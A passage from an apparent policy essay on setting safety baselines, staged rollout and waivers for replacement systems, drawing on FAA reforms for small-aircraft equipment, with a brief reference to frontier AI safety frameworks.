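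The organisation can avoid this problem by applying the same ceiling and deadline to both systems and using the safer one until the deadline. In the example, the candidate would go into service at once, and its vendor would have, say, two years to reduce its errors from 15 to 10. Once the system is installed, however, the vendor can plead for more time. The organisation can make this less tempting by holding back part of the price until the system meets the ceiling.

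A baseline also needs a date. When the FAA rewrote its rules for small aircraft in 2017, it replaced detailed design requirements with statements of what an aircraft must achieve, and accepted industry standards as one way to show compliance. According to the FAA's *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction* (2022), those standards had to provide "at least the same level of safety" as a specific earlier version of the rules, amendment 23-64. This guards against the baseline drifting each time the industry standards are revised.

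To keep a dated baseline current, the organisation can tighten it when a safer system comes into use and never loosen it. It should base each change on a long record of use, because a single lucky test result could set a standard that no system can match, including the one that was tested.

Whoever picks the date for measuring the baseline can pick a bad year for the incumbent, or neglect its maintenance beforehand. A baseline that companies may revise is even weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that reserves the right to change its danger thresholds if other companies' models cross higher thresholds and the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's own board must approve the change, with advice from outside experts. This is better than letting the product team decide, but the board answers to the same investors.

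### Letting a candidate in by stages

Most acceptance decisions don't have to cover every case at once. Suppose the organisation in the example first lets the candidate handle 10,000 real cases. If the candidate made 80 errors per 10,000, twice the incumbent's rate, the trial would cause about 40 extra errors and expose the problem. If the candidate is as safe as it is in the example, rejecting it for a year would cause 2,500 extra errors. When a good trial result would prevent that year's delay, the trial is worth running unless the organisation is already more than 98% sure that the candidate has the higher error rate. After a good result, it could move to 100,000 cases, and then to all of them.

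Staged release works only for harm that appears early and stays small. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 cases has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 10,000. If a single copy of a system could do catastrophic harm, limiting the number of customers gives little protection.

A vendor can also make the first stage easy by choosing where it takes place, such as an office that handles simple cases. Random assignment of cases prevents this. A developer could exploit time limits in a similar way. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during one deployment period. Over ten such periods the chance is about 1%, so a developer could meet the threshold by asking for shorter approvals. Limiting the chance of catastrophe per year would remove this advantage.

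A waiver allows a candidate that has failed a test to be accepted under certain conditions. Unlike the US military's waivers for munitions, a good waiver would require proof that the candidate is safer than the system in use, and it would expire on a set date. The obvious abuse is to renew it indefinitely based on the same improvement plan. Reducing the number of units it covers at each renewal would make that progressively less attractive.

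### How the FAA made safety equipment easier to approve

In small aircraft, a safety requirement kept worse equipment in use. An attitude indicator shows a pilot in cloud whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down. In many older aircraft, a vacuum pump drives it. The FAA's *Replacement of Vacuum Driven Attitude Indicators* (2015) reports that these instruments average only a few hundred hours between failures and tend to fail slowly, so pilots may not notice. An earlier FAA study found that vacuum failures were a significant factor in fatal accidents in cloud.

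Electronic attitude indicators may be substantially more reliable than the older ones they replace. But a rule written for the first large electronic displays required a separate backup instrument in case the display failed, and the FAA acknowledged that this had become an unintended barrier to simple replacements. As a result, pilots kept using older indicators that failed often. The FAA's 2015 policy allowed a direct swap in aircraft under 6,000 pounds if the new indicator had its own standby battery. AIN's *EAA Gets STC for ASTM'd Dynon EFIS in Certified Aircraft* (April 2016) reported the first approval of a main attitude indicator that lacked the FAA's usual technical authorisation, and the indicator cost less than $2,300.

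The broader reform began with the angle-of-attack indicator, which no rule required. The device shows how close a wing is to stalling, or suddenly losing lift. Loss of control in flight, often after a stall, accounted for about 40% of fatal accidents in small aircraft between 2001 and 2010. Yet strict certification rules made such devices too expensive for most owners, and they did not keep untested equipment out of the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation observed that pilots did without the latest equipment or carried uncertified handheld gadgets, which could distract them.

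In February 2014, the FAA memo *Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems* (Hempe and Seipel, 2014) set out a simpler route to approval. Manufacturers could certify for themselves that their indicators met an industry standard. The device could not replace the aircraft's stall warning, and its failure must not endanger the aircraft. The memo would expire after three years unless the FAA extended it or made it part of a permanent order. By July, manufacturers had introduced four new indicators, according to the *Angle of Attack Indicator Update* (2017) from the GAJSC, a joint committee of government and industry.

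The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) extended the approach to other optional equipment. A device can be approved by this route only if its expected safety benefits exceed its risks and the consequences of its failure would be minor. Evaluators assume that the device will fail, however unlikely that is, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove a very low failure rate, which is the expensive part of certification.

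*Seeing NORSEE Benefits*, Croft's article for the FAA's own magazine, describes the scheme's first three years. By the end of February 2019, the agency had issued about a dozen approvals, for products ranging from USB chargers to a small multi-function display. A sun visor maker got its first approval in a month and a half, compared with the year and a half to two years it usually needed under the older route. The display's maker estimated that getting to market cost about 90% less, but reported no such saving in time. The FAA excluded complex autopilots from the scheme and found that some applications did nothing for safety.

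Approval became easier, but the evidence that the indicators make flying safer is mixed. *Enhancing General Aviation Aircraft Safety* (Kugler, 2015) analysed 1,616 landing approaches and found that fitting an indicator did not by itself make a stable approach significantly more likely. Later data in the GAJSC's update were more encouraging, showing that pilots with indicators lowered the nose about 0.7° more in the final turn, where a nose held too high can lead to a stall.

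Dillman, Pruchnicki and colleagues (2018), in *Angle of Attack Equipment in General Aviation Operations*, ran an experiment at three universities. They divided fairly inexperienced pilots into four groups, which had training, an angle-of-attack display, both or neither, and measured how much each aircraft's flight path varied in the last 30 seconds before landing. On normal approaches the display made no significant difference. At one university, pilots with both did best on runways without guidance lights, but those with only one did worse than those with neither. Also at one university, untrained pilots with the display flew less stable approaches than the other groups when the instructor simulated an engine failure.

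That last result exposes a gap in the FAA's hard limit, because the evaluation assumes that the device fails and these displays were working. The policy also tells designers to consider how much training pilots will need, but that is a softer requirement. A manufacturer could also exploit the route by calling a product supplemental while knowing pilots will rely on it. The FAA's main defence is a label saying the device is not a primary instrument, and the agency doesn't normally audit the factory. That level of supervision is reasonable for a sun visor but would be reckless for an autopilot.

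Accident figures can't show how much the reform contributed to the decline in fatal accidents. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives 0.83 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the 2017 financial year, 0.95 in 2019, 0.90 in 2022 and an estimated 0.68 in 2024. FAA Safety Briefing (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 0.61 for 2025. The FAA was also expanding its weather cameras, pilot training and collection of flight data during those years, and AVweb's *Making GA Safety Policy* cautions against crediting safety programmes alone for the decline. Separating the effect of the new equipment would require knowing which aircraft carried it. The 2016 policy recommended a database of units delivered and feedback from users, but only "when practical".
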